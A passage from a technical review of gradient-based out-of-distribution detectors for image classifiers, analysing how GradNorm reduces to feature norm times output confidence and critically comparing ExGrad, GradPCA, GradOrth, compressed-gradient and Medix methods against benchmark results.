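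Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to the probabilities becoming almost uniform, which pushes all scores towards zero. That cannot be the whole reason, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. At a high temperature,

pₖ − 1/C ≈ (fₖ − f̄) / (C · T)

where f̄ is the average logit. The score then depends on how far all the logits spread around their average, multiplied by the size of the features. Detection gets worse because this spread separates the images less well than the probabilities at T = 1 do. The levelling-off fits this account, since the ranking converges as T grows.

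Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as free of hyperparameters, and users have nothing to tune. But the last layer, the L1 norm and T = 1 did best in comparisons on the same four datasets that produced the headline result of 54.7%, so that figure may be somewhat optimistic for other unfamiliar images.

### Training a second classifier on gradient norms

Lee and AlRegib train a classifier on gradient norms instead of using the norm itself as a score. For each image, they compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient for every set of weights and biases and put the results into one vector. A small neural network with two fully connected layers then learns to classify these vectors as familiar or unfamiliar. They use 40% of the vectors for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing.

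With an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 99.8% on house numbers, compared with 88.3% for the MSP, 94.9% for ODIN and 97.1% for the full Mahalanobis detector. On LSUN, it matched the Mahalanobis detector at 99.9%. On TinyImageNet, it had 93.2%, compared with 99.7% for the Mahalanobis detector.

These results assume that the user already has examples of the unfamiliar inputs. The second classifier trains on images from the same dataset as its test images. The original ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors also used some unfamiliar images, but ODIN used them only to choose two settings, while a neural network can learn any difference between two particular datasets.

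High AUROCs also do not support the hypothesis behind this design, because the second classifier can learn that unfamiliar images have larger norms in one layer and smaller norms in another. It would work equally well if Lee and AlRegib's prediction about the sign of the difference were false everywhere.

Oberdiek and colleagues trained logistic regressions to separate correctly from incorrectly classified digits, using the entropy of the prediction and gradient statistics from every layer but no unfamiliar examples. They then applied the regressions to other images. With a penalty that removes weak predictors, the AUROC on letters was 89.3%, compared with 88.4% for the entropy alone. Without the penalty, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images fell from 99.4% to 80.3%. Adding some unfamiliar images to the training data considerably improved detection of images far from the digits.

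Huang and colleagues reran Lee and AlRegib's method on ImageNet, training its classifier on random noise instead of real unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 was 70.2%, close to the energy score's 71.0% and much worse than GradNorm's 54.7%. It was 43.4% on Textures, better than GradNorm, but 87.9% on Places. A classifier trained to recognise noise seems to carry over to textures better than to scenes.

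Lee and AlRegib also trained their detector to recognise corrupted images. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% on CIFAR-10 images with mild blur, noise or fog. A slightly blurred photo of a dog is still familiar by the definition in the first section, so a detector this sensitive to image quality could reject many images that the classifier classifies correctly. The detector was less sensitive on traffic signs, where its AUROC for the mildest noise was 50.2%.

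Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the approach, adding a DenseNet and a set of adversarial attacks. TinyImageNet was again the hardest case for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The method's AUROC was 96.9% with the ResNet and 96.4% with the DenseNet, while the Mahalanobis detector reached 99.7% and 99.5%. They point out that TinyImageNet is the test set most similar to CIFAR-10 in the types and sizes of its objects, and conclude that the gap in gradient size shrinks as the unfamiliar images become more like the training data.

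## Whether gradient-norm scores reduce to feature size and output confidence

A detector can compute GradNorm's score without backpropagating anything. With its uniform target, the last-layer derivative from the previous section is the feature zᵢ times pₖ − 1/C, where C is the number of classes. All the derivatives together form an outer product, a matrix whose entries each multiply one number from the feature vector by one number from the output:

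∂D/∂W = (1/T) · z (p − u)ᵀ

Here u is the uniform distribution. Every row of the matrix repeats the same list, p − u, scaled by one feature. When we add up the absolute values, each feature multiplies the same sum, so the score splits into two factors:

S(x) = (1/T) · ‖z‖₁ · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

The left factor is the feature norm, the sum of the absolute activations. The right factor measures how far the prediction is from uniform. It is zero if all classes are equally likely and close to 2 if one of many classes has all the probability.

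Suppose a classifier with four classes gives a familiar image the features (2, 1, 0), whose norm is 3, and the probabilities (0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04). At T = 1 the gradient is:

| Feature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute values add up to 3.36. The shortcut gives the same answer. The probabilities differ from 0.25 by 0.56, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.21, which add up to 1.12, and 3 × 1.12 = 3.36. An unfamiliar image with a feature norm of 1.5 and probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a distance of 0.40 from uniform, so its score is 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. The familiar image scores 5.6 times as high because its feature norm is 2 times as large and its distance from uniform is 2.8 times as large.

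The gradient norm also factorises for targets other than the uniform one and for Lp norms other than L1. If a loss depends on the last-layer weights only through the logits, its gradient with respect to those weights for one image is the outer product of z and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The Lp norm of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' Lp norms, so changing the target or the norm changes only the factors. The factorisation also holds when the layer's biases are included. Igoe and colleagues point out that a bias acts like an extra feature that always equals 1, so including the biases adds 1 to the L1 norm of the features.

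### Two readings of the same formula

In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues derived the factorisation themselves and used it to explain why GradNorm works. In their view, the score captures joint information from the features and the output. They tested each factor separately on the ImageNet network. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent.

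| Unfamiliar images | Feature norm alone | Distance from uniform alone | Product (GradNorm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 77.8 | 66.1 | 50.0 |
| SUN | 61.9 | 69.5 | 46.5 |
| Places | 76.4 | 76.0 | 60.9 |
| Textures | 67.8 | 81.1 | 61.4 |
| Average | 71.0 | 73.2 | 54.7 |

The product beat each factor alone on every dataset, so the two factors must make many of their mistakes on different images. The feature norm did better on SUN and Textures, and the output factor did better on iNaturalist. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* still described GradNorm in terms of these two factors in 2025.

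Igoe and colleagues accept the algebra but argue that GradNorm works only because it combines the size of the features with the shape of the output, and that gradients are a roundabout way to compute that combination.

They are right that the last-layer gradient contains no information beyond z and p, since it is a function of those two alone and a single forward pass already yields both. Huang and colleagues' statement that GradNorm uses information "solely obtained from the gradient space" is therefore hard to defend for this layer. Differentiating the KL divergence may still lead to an unusually good way of combining the two factors. One can test this by trying combinations that do not come from the gradient.

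### Other combinations of features and output

Igoe and colleagues ran two sets of tests. The small-scale tests used pre-trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and treated the other two datasets as out-of-distribution for each network, which gives six pairings. The large-scale tests repeated Huang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark with the same type of network. They scored images with several functions of the output, both alone and multiplied by the feature norm ‖z‖₁. The table shows the average AUROC in per cent.

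| Output score | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, × feature norm | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, × feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Distance from uniform | 93.5 | 90.6 (GradNorm) | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On the small datasets, GradNorm did worse than its own output factor in five of the six pairings. The exception was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where the feature norm raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. The averages differ by about three points, while the standard deviation across pairings is six to nine points. None of the pairings includes new classes that resemble the known ones, because the four with CIFAR-10 are far-OOD, and MNIST and the house numbers show the same ten digits in different styles. The small tests therefore give little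 reason to prefer one output score to another, but the feature norm can hurt detection.

On ImageNet, multiplying by the feature norm improved the MSP, the energy score and the distance from uniform. The best product was the feature norm times the energy score, which had an AUROC of 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm, and beat GradNorm on all four out-of-distribution datasets. This is direct evidence against the weaker claim, because the best combination did not come from the KL gradient. But the advantage is small and was measured on one network.

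Adding the same number to every logit can also reverse how the energy product ranks two images, though not how GradNorm ranks them, because it shifts the energy score without changing the training loss. Suppose one image has an energy score of 10 and a feature norm of 2, and another has an energy score of 6 and a feature norm of 3. Their products are 20 and 18. If we add 10 to every logit, the products become 40 and 48.

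Igoe and colleagues then varied the norm of the features, trying twelve norms with each of the four output scores. Multiplying the 0.3-norm by the energy score gave 91.7%, more than five points above GradNorm. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they picked the best of the 48 combinations on the test images. The result shows that the choice of norm matters a great deal, but it is not a reliable estimate of how that combination would do on new data.

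In the last row of the table, the output factor seems to have had almost no influence on the product. The product's AUROCs on the four ImageNet test sets were 74.8%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 72.9%, nearly identical to the 74.3%, 78.7%, 72.8% and 72.8% that Huang and colleagues measured for the feature norm alone. This is odd because, with 1,000 classes, the sum of squared probabilities can range from 0.001 to 1, so it should have a strong effect on the product. The result would make sense if the code computed one minus the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes, where the formula has the sum, because the factor would then always lie between 0.999 and 1. Igoe and colleagues suggest instead that the result is related to the large number of classes.

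### ExGrad, a gradient score whose factors conflict

Igoe and colleagues also designed a new gradient score, ExGrad. GradNorm averages the gradients for all possible labels and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm of the gradient for each label and then averages the norms, weighting each label by the probability that the network gives it. For label k, the L1 norm over the last layer is (2/T)(1 − pₖ)‖z‖₁, so the average is

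S(x) = (2/T) · ‖z‖₁ · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

A confident prediction lowers this score and a large feature norm raises it, so the two effects conflict, as they did with the predicted-class target in the previous section. In the four-class example, the output factor is 0.33 for the familiar image and 0.70 for the unfamiliar one. Multiplying by the feature norms gives nearly equal scores of 1.97 and 2.10.

The results fit this account. On the small datasets, ExGrad's average AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm and 93.3% for ExGrad's output factor alone. On ImageNet, ExGrad's AUROC was 69.4%, more than ten points below that of its output factor. A gradient norm can therefore perform worse than its factors, and the factorisation makes it possible to predict when.

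### The feature-extraction hypothesis

Lee and AlRegib proposed that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients because the network lacks the features to represent them. Igoe and colleagues call this the "feature-extraction hypothesis."

In their test of it, described in the previous section, the loss combined the new image with ten training images, and the last layer alone beat all layers together by 92.5% to 78.7% on average. The individual pairings give a less dramatic picture:

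| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | MNIST | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| MNIST | House numbers | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2% | 92.1% |

The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the score for all layers was no better than guessing. On the other four pairings, both versions averaged about 93%. The score for all layers may have failed on that network because the score adds the gradients of the ten training images to that of the new image before taking the norm. If the training images' gradients were much larger in the network's early layers, the new image would hardly affect the result.

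The test still counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that all layers together should perform best, because they did so in only one of six pairings. The test is weak evidence that earlier layers make detection worse in general.

### Why familiar inputs tend to have larger features

Because the feature norm is one factor in GradNorm, GradNorm inherits its strengths and weaknesses. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a common explanation for why unseen images have lower feature norms. When a network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening the image's feature vector widens the gaps between the logits and lowers the loss, so training increases the norms of training images but not of unseen ones. Yu, Shin and colleagues add that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can also activate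 a network's filters, so a large norm doesn't guarantee that the input is familiar.

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue that this explanation is not general. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the feature norms overall, but the norms still clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar images. *T2FNorm* (2023) rescales all feature vectors during training and leaves them unscaled only for detection, where unfamiliar inputs are expected to have shorter vectors.

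Park and colleagues explain the feature norm as a kind of confidence. They replace each weight that links a feature to a class with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and call the result a hidden classifier. ReLU features are never negative, so a hidden logit cannot exceed the sum of the features, which is the L1 norm. The logit equals the norm if every active feature has a weight of +1.

In the animal classifier from the first section, the cat photograph has the features (3, 1, 0) and the signs for "cat" are (+1, −1, −1). The hidden logit is 3 − 1 = 2 and the norm is 3 + 1 = 4. They differ because the second feature is active but has a negative sign for "cat". Park and colleagues prove that the gap closes if training aligns the signs with the active features. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank as training progressed.

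On this account, GradNorm multiplies two measures of confidence, one from the output and one from the layer below. This fits the observation in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) that larger feature norms go with larger logits and higher probabilities. But the account assumes, without explaining why, that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

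Park and colleagues also varied the training labels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random binary labels still gave its training images larger norms than unfamiliar images, but one trained with the same label for every image did not. With random labels, the difference did not extend to new CIFAR-10 images, because that required images with the same label to resemble each other. Learning to tell images apart thus seems to produce the difference in norm, and giving similar images the same label seems to extend it to new images like those in the training set.

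Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the weight matrices of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 respond mainly to a few directions, and that the activations from familiar images lie mostly along them. Rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs moved the activations away from those directions, so each layer passed on less of the signal, and the effect grew in the later layers. With little signal left, the output depended mainly on the network's biases. In these networks, the biases alone produced roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

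This mechanism would lower both of GradNorm's factors at once. As the features shrink, the prediction moves towards each class's share of the training data, which is uniform if the classes are equally common. With unequal classes, the output factor would not fall to zero. If four classes made up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the training data, a network that ignored its input would still be at a distance of 0.90 from uniform, not far below the 1.12 of the confident prediction above. GradNorm's uniform target may therefore suit balanced datasets best, though this is an inference from the formula, not a result reported by Kang and colleagues. Most of their shifted images showed known classes in an altered form, so the evidence is weaker for new kinds of object. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

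Dietterich and Guyer's feature counts, described in the first section, are more directly relevant to new kinds of object. They also plotted the feature vectors and found that training had pulled the known classes away from the centre into separate clusters, while the new classes mostly stayed near the centre.

### When the feature norm fails

The pattern does not hold in every network. Park and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 92.4% for the plain L1 norm on a CIFAR-10 network, but only 58.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The average was 63.8% on a vision transformer with a hidden layer added for the norm. They point out that this transformer ends in layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and can erase information about their size. On such networks, GradNorm would multiply the output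 factor by a norm that is close to noise.

Park and colleagues found that the number of active units in their ResNet-50 was much more informative than the norm, and that familiar images activated fewer units. They therefore divide the L1 norm by the number of active units, which gives the average strength of the active ones. For example, a familiar image with the features (4, 0, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one with (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a norm of 4, but their averages are 4 and 1. The division raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 58.0% to 92.3%.

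The finding fits one detail in Dietterich and Guyer's counts, where new classes activated fewer features at every threshold except the lowest ones. It is harder to reconcile with the best score from Igoe and colleagues, a 0.3-norm. This norm rises mainly with the number of active features, so its success suggests that familiar images activated more features, or activated them more evenly, in Igoe and colleagues' ImageNet network. The two networks differ in architecture and training, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

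The same difference in size can also harm detectors that measure distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that, in the transformer SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis detector treated images with long feature vectors as unfamiliar and missed the many unfamiliar images whose vectors were short. Lengthening these short vectors improved detection, and shortening them further made it worse. GradNorm, by contrast, treats a short feature vector as evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

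### Gradients that the reduction does not cover

The factorisation applies to the gradient norm of the last layer for a single image. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is also an outer product, of the layer's input activations and an error signal from the layers above. That signal depends on the weights of those layers and on which of their units are active, so the features and probabilities at the end of the network do not determine it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products. These terms can cancel, and the norm of the sum generally does not factorise.

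Gradients of earlier layers could thus contain information that z and p lack, but plain norms have captured little of it. Huang and colleagues got worse results from every earlier block than from the last layer. For the seven gradient scores that Igoe and colleagues tried on the small datasets, including all layers changed the average AUROC by between −2.5 and +1.1 points.

However, a single gradient norm over the whole network can be dominated by the layers with the largest norms, which hides whatever the others might contribute. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* found that, in generative models, the gradient norms of different layers differ by orders of magnitude and those of randomly chosen layers do not correlate strongly. Yu and colleagues found that the choice of layer also matters for activations, since the norm from a block other than the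 last can be the better indicator. They choose the block using only familiar images and altered versions of them.

The norm also discards the gradient's direction. Two images with the features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3) and the same probabilities have the same GradNorm score, although different features produced their predictions. *GROOD* (2023) places an artificial reference point for unfamiliar inputs in feature space and differentiates a loss that includes it. The length of the resulting gradient equals the softmax probability of that reference point, so the norm again reduces to an output score. GROOD compares the full gradient vectors because their direction shows which way the features deviate from the point. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that compressed gradients of familiar images form clusters separate from those of unfamiliar ones.

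In the last layer, even the gradient's direction is a function of z and p, so a detector that compares feature vectors and probabilities directly has access to the same information. Only gradients from earlier layers, or with respect to the input, can provide more. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but doubt that the methods existing at the time used any information that could not be obtained more easily another way.

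## Scores from the direction of the gradient

Several recent detectors use the direction of the gradient, which its norm discards. A gradient has one component per weight, often millions of them, but in a trained classifier the gradients of training images lie mostly along a few directions. The detectors treat an input as suspect if its gradient points elsewhere.

### From training gradients to a score

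The detectors differ in detail but share most of these steps:

1. Choose a quantity to differentiate, such as a logit or a loss, and the weights to differentiate it by. Compute the gradient for each training image and subtract the average gradient.
2. Compress the gradients, for example by averaging them within each class.
3. Find the principal components, which are the directions along which the compressed gradients vary most. Keep the leading ones, which together span the gradient subspace.
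4. Compute the gradient of a new input, subtract the training average to get g, and project g onto the subspace.
5. Compare the projection Pg with g. One common score is the share of the length that survives, ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖. It is 1 for a gradient inside the subspace and 0 for one at a right angle to it.

Suppose a network has two weights and its training gradients are (4, 3), (−4, −3), (8, 6) and (−8, −6). They average to zero and all lie on the line with direction (0.8, 0.6). Two new inputs have the gradients (4, 3) and (0, 5), which both have an L2 norm of 5. The first gradient lies on the line, so its share is 1. The projection of the second onto the line has length 3, so its share is 0.6, and the part perpendicular to the line has length 4.

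The share doesn't depend on the gradient's length. A gradient of (0.04, 0.03) also scores 1, and (0, 500) also scores 0.6. The classical PCA score is the length of the part outside the subspace, so it would be 4 for (0, 5) and 400 for (0, 500).

Compression is necessary because principal components normally come from a covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight. For a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights, that matrix has about 125 trillion entries. A matrix with one row and one column per training image contains the same information, but it still has 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

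### The neural tangent kernel and GradPCA

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix of inner products between training images' gradients, to one row per class. Each entry measures how much learning from one image changes the output for another. If the network takes a small step along the gradient of image A, the output for image B changes by about the step size times the inner product. For example, if the gradients are (4, 3) and (8, 6), the inner product is 50, so a step of 0.01 raises B's output by about 0.5. If they are (4, 3) and (−3, 4), the inner product is 0 and B's output stays about the same.

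The kernel stays fixed during training in theoretical networks of infinite width, but it changes in real networks. The gradients for images of the same class come to have large inner products, and those for images of different classes small ones. This is called NTK alignment. Training on one cat photograph then affects the output for other cats much more than the output for dogs.

If alignment were perfect, all images of a class would have the same gradient. The 50,000 gradients for CIFAR-10 would be ten vectors, each repeated 5,000 times, and the ten class averages would give the same principal components as the full set. GradPCA relies on this approximation. It computes the average gradient of each class, subtracts the overall average, and puts the results into a matrix G with one column per class. For each eigenvector v of GᵀG, a 10 × 10 matrix for CIFAR-10, with eigenvalue σ, the corresponding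 principal component is

u = Gv / √σ

The detector keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variance and uses the ratio ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖ as its score. It needs the labels of the training images but no out-of-distribution examples. Computing the class averages took about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet on one GPU.

### What the theorems guarantee

Seleznova and colleagues prove that an input is unfamiliar if any part of its gradient lies outside the subspace that contains the gradients of familiar inputs. "Unfamiliar" here means outside the support of the training distribution, so that distribution practically never produces inputs near it. They chose this definition because no detector works against every possible unfamiliar distribution. Someone could always build such a distribution from inputs that the detector accepts.

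To prove this, let v be the part of the new input's gradient that lies outside the subspace. The gradients of familiar inputs have a mean squared component of zero along v, so the probability that a familiar input's gradient has a nonzero component along v is zero. If the new input were familiar, inputs close to it would also occur with positive probability. Since the gradient varies continuously there, their gradients would also have a nonzero component along v, which is a contradiction.

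The theorem holds for any continuous function of the input, including the feature vector, so it gives no reason to prefer gradients. It also requires the gradients of familiar inputs to have no component at all in some directions. If those gradients span the whole space, even if they extend only slightly in some directions, no gradient lies outside their span and the detector catches nothing. Seleznova and colleagues use this to explain why the method would fail on logits, which training spreads over all available directions.

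A second theorem allows for some error. It assumes that the true covariance matrix of the gradients has rank C, the number of classes, and that the estimated one differs from it by at most ε. If λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true matrix, an input is certainly unfamiliar when

(‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖)² < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

The bound is 0.78 when ε is a tenth of λ. It falls to zero when ε is a third of λ, so the theorem can no longer certify any input.

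GradPCA reverses the situation the theorem assumes, because its estimate has low rank by construction while the true matrix, as the paper acknowledges, may have full rank. The theorems explain why an empty direction would be useful, but they don't guarantee that GradPCA's decisions on a real network are correct.

### GradPCA's results and what its default version computes

Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on networks trained only on the familiar dataset and on networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, then fine-tuned. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent for five of the networks. GradOrth is another gradient-subspace detector, and "PCA on features" finds principal components of the feature vectors.

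| Familiar data and network | GradPCA | GradOrth | PCA on features | Nearest neighbour on features | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 20.2 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 4.9 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 36.8 | 40.4 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 27.9 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet, pre-trained | 66.2 | 95.9 | 64.4 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 36.6 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 75.9 | 56.6 |

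GradPCA's strength is that it never fails badly. It had the highest average AUROC across the paper's benchmarks. The paper places it among the top three methods in virtually every setting, but on CIFAR-10 it ranked fourth of 16 by AUROC on the pre-trained network and sixth on the other network. On the pre-trained ImageNet network, it had the best AUROC of the standard methods, 82.1%, but kernel PCA on features had a lower FPR95, 56.1%.

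By default, GradPCA differentiates only with respect to the output layer's weights. The paper variously describes the scalar it differentiates as the largest logit, the average logit and the sum of the logits. In all three cases the gradient can be written down without backpropagation.

For the average or the sum of the logits, the derivative with respect to the weight linking feature i to class k is zᵢ times the same constant for every class. Up to that constant, the gradient is the feature vector z repeated once per class. Repeating the vectors repeats their principal components in the same way and doesn't change the share of a vector that a projection keeps, so default GradPCA is equivalent to PCA on the class averages of the feature vectors.

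The gradient of the largest logit contains z in the positions of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. If the network classifies its training images correctly and the average has not yet been subtracted, the score is the cosine similarity between z and the average feature vector of the predicted class.

This weakens one of the paper's arguments for gradients, that they have many more dimensions than features and are therefore harder to imitate. With the average logit, the output-layer gradient has no more independent dimensions than the features. Storing the gradients also wastes memory, since the 1,000 ImageNet class averages take up to 7.5 GB as gradients of a ResNet with 2,048 features, but only about 8 MB as feature vectors.

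Discarding the gradient's length can also hide differences between inputs. The fox in the first section has the cat's features at exactly half strength, so both images get the same score before centring, while GradNorm separates them.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, taking gradients with respect to the weights of the network's fourth block instead of the output layer reduced the FPR95 on the pre-trained network from 20.2% to 10.4%. Gradients from earlier layers can thus contain information that output-layer gradients lack, although the nearest-neighbour detector still did better using features alone.

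The best result, 3.0%, came from a variant that finds principal components from a batch of individual gradients instead of from the class averages. If that variant also used output-layer gradients, as the default does, the gain came from keeping more directions, and features would provide it too.

### GradOrth

GradOrth, which Sima Behpour and colleagues published in 2023, takes its subspace directly from the features. According to Seleznova and colleagues, it finds the main directions of the last layer's activations on training images, then compares them with the gradient of GradNorm's loss.

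Seleznova and colleagues object that there is no proof that the main directions of the activations are also the main directions of the gradients. The objection is weaker for the output layer, where the gradient is the outer product of the feature vector z and p − u. If the feature vectors of familiar inputs lie in a subspace, the z factors of their gradients lie in it too.

The same algebra shows that GradOrth needs no gradient. Projecting the gradient replaces z with its projection Pz, so the length of the projected gradient is

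‖Pz‖ · ‖p − u‖

in L2 norms. This is GradNorm with a different norm and with the features outside the subspace removed. If a detector divides by the length of the full gradient, the output factor cancels and leaves ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖, which depends only on the features.

GradOrth's results in the table are erratic. It slightly beat GradPCA on the ImageNet network trained from scratch but had an FPR95 of 95.9% on the pre-trained one, no better than guessing. Seleznova and colleagues had to write their own implementation because no official code existed, so some of the failures may come from differences between their version and the original.

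### Compressed gradients of the whole network

The reduction to features does not apply to a detector that differentiates with respect to all the weights. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues differentiate the energy score, which needs no label, in this way. They rescale each component of the gradient using its mean and typical size on training images, a step related to the Fisher information in the next section. They then project the result onto a subspace.

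Wu and colleagues build the subspace in one of two ways. For smaller networks, they approximate the leading principal components, usually 200, with an iterative method that took 14 hours on four GPUs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second way, averaging the gradients within each class, took about 20 seconds.

Class averages take less computation than principal components but lose much more information. With ten class averages, about 68% of the length of a familiar test gradient lay outside the subspace, compared with 8% for 200 principal components, so these rescaled gradients were far from perfectly aligned with the classes. Detection was also worse with class averages: a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 of 39.1%, compared with 21.6% for the 200 components. The same score on ordinary feature vectors gave 27.6%, so gradients compressed to class averages performed worse than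 features.

For images of house numbers, 87% of the gradient's length lay outside the 200-component subspace, against 8% for familiar images. This percentage could be a detection score by itself, but Wu and colleagues decided that finding the part outside would take too much computation. They seem to have overestimated the computation needed when the principal components are orthogonal. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the part outside is the squared length of the gradient minus that of its projection, and the detector already computes both vectors.

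Instead, they substitute the projected gradient for the feature vector in existing detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector gives the cleanest comparison between features and gradients because it trains no extra layer. The table shows its average FPR95 in per cent.

| Familiar data and network | Features | Compressed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 27.6 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 56.4 | 36.8 |
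| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 23.0 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 56.3 | 43.4 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 86.5 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 60.4 | 56.3 |

Gradients did better in all eight cases, which is the best evidence in this section that they contain more information than the final features, but the gain was sometimes negligible. The Wide ResNet, which improved least, was the only CIFAR-10 network to use class averages. On the ImageNet MobileNet and DenseNet, the nearest-neighbour detector was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of about 50% on features. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is close to the CIFAR-10 training data, gradients lowered the ResNet-18's FPR95 from 48.0% to 41.3%, but AUROC rose only from 90.5% to 91.5%.

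The headline ImageNet result is less secure because the whole gain comes from one dataset, Places. With ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, Wu and colleagues report that switching from features to gradients cut the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 from 30.7% to 23.0%. The FPR95 with gradients was 0.00% on Places. On SUN, which also consists of scenes, it was 45.3% with gradients and 24.1% with features. Without Places, the averages are 29.8% for features and 30.7% for gradients.

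Wu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space. However, the other three networks had error rates of 35% or more on Places with every gradient-based score, so the result seems at least as likely to come from something specific to that one experiment, such as how the images were processed.

On those three networks, the best gradient-based detector still beat the best feature-based one by five to seven points. Part of that margin may come from training, because the gradient versions of the MSP, energy and ReAct detectors use a new linear classifier trained on the compressed gradients of 50,000 labelled images, while the feature versions use the network's existing output layer. A fairer test would also train a new classifier on the features.

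Seleznova and colleagues also tested this method, using class averages, and could not reproduce gains of that size. On their two ImageNet networks, its FPR95 was 78.3% and 60.8%, slightly worse than the energy score's.

Whole-network gradients are also slow to compute and take a lot of memory to store. Detection took 687 milliseconds per image with a ResNet-18, almost all of it spent computing the gradient, whereas GradPCA processed over 2,000 CIFAR images per second. Storing 1,000 class averages for a ResNet-50 with 25.56 million weights would take about 100 GB in single precision.

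### Using gradients to find outliers in unlabelled data

Gradient directions can also help select training data. A deployed classifier collects unlabelled images, some familiar and some not, and a developer who could identify the unfamiliar ones could use them to train a better detector. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) tries to find these unfamiliar images.

1. Train a classifier on labelled familiar images and compute its average loss gradient on them.
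2. Compute the gradient of each unlabelled image, using the predicted class as its label.
3. Take the median of these gradients separately for each component, and measure its distance from the familiar average.
4. Remove the images whose removal brings the median closest to that average. Repeat until the distance hardly changes.
5. Train a detector to separate the removed images from the labelled ones.

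The method uses the median because a minority of unusual gradients can shift it only a little. Like the subspace methods above, it compares gradients component by component instead of by length, but it does not use a subspace.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Medix had an average FPR95 of 0.8%, against 3.4% for WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled mixtures. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 5.4% and 6.7%. Half of the unlabelled images in these tests came from the same unfamiliar dataset later used to test the detector, and Abbas and colleagues chose Medix's settings to maximise detection performance. The results are therefore not comparable with those of post-hoc detectors, which are built without unfamiliar images.

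The paper also proves bounds on the errors of an ideal version of the filter, which the algorithm only approximates. If a fraction π of the unlabelled images is unfamiliar, the bound on the share of familiar images wrongly removed includes the term π / (1 − π). At π = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, this term is 1, so the bound does not rule out the filter removing every familiar image. At the same π, the bound on the share of unfamiliar images missed is at least 0.5, which random selection would achieve, so the support for the filter comes from experiments.

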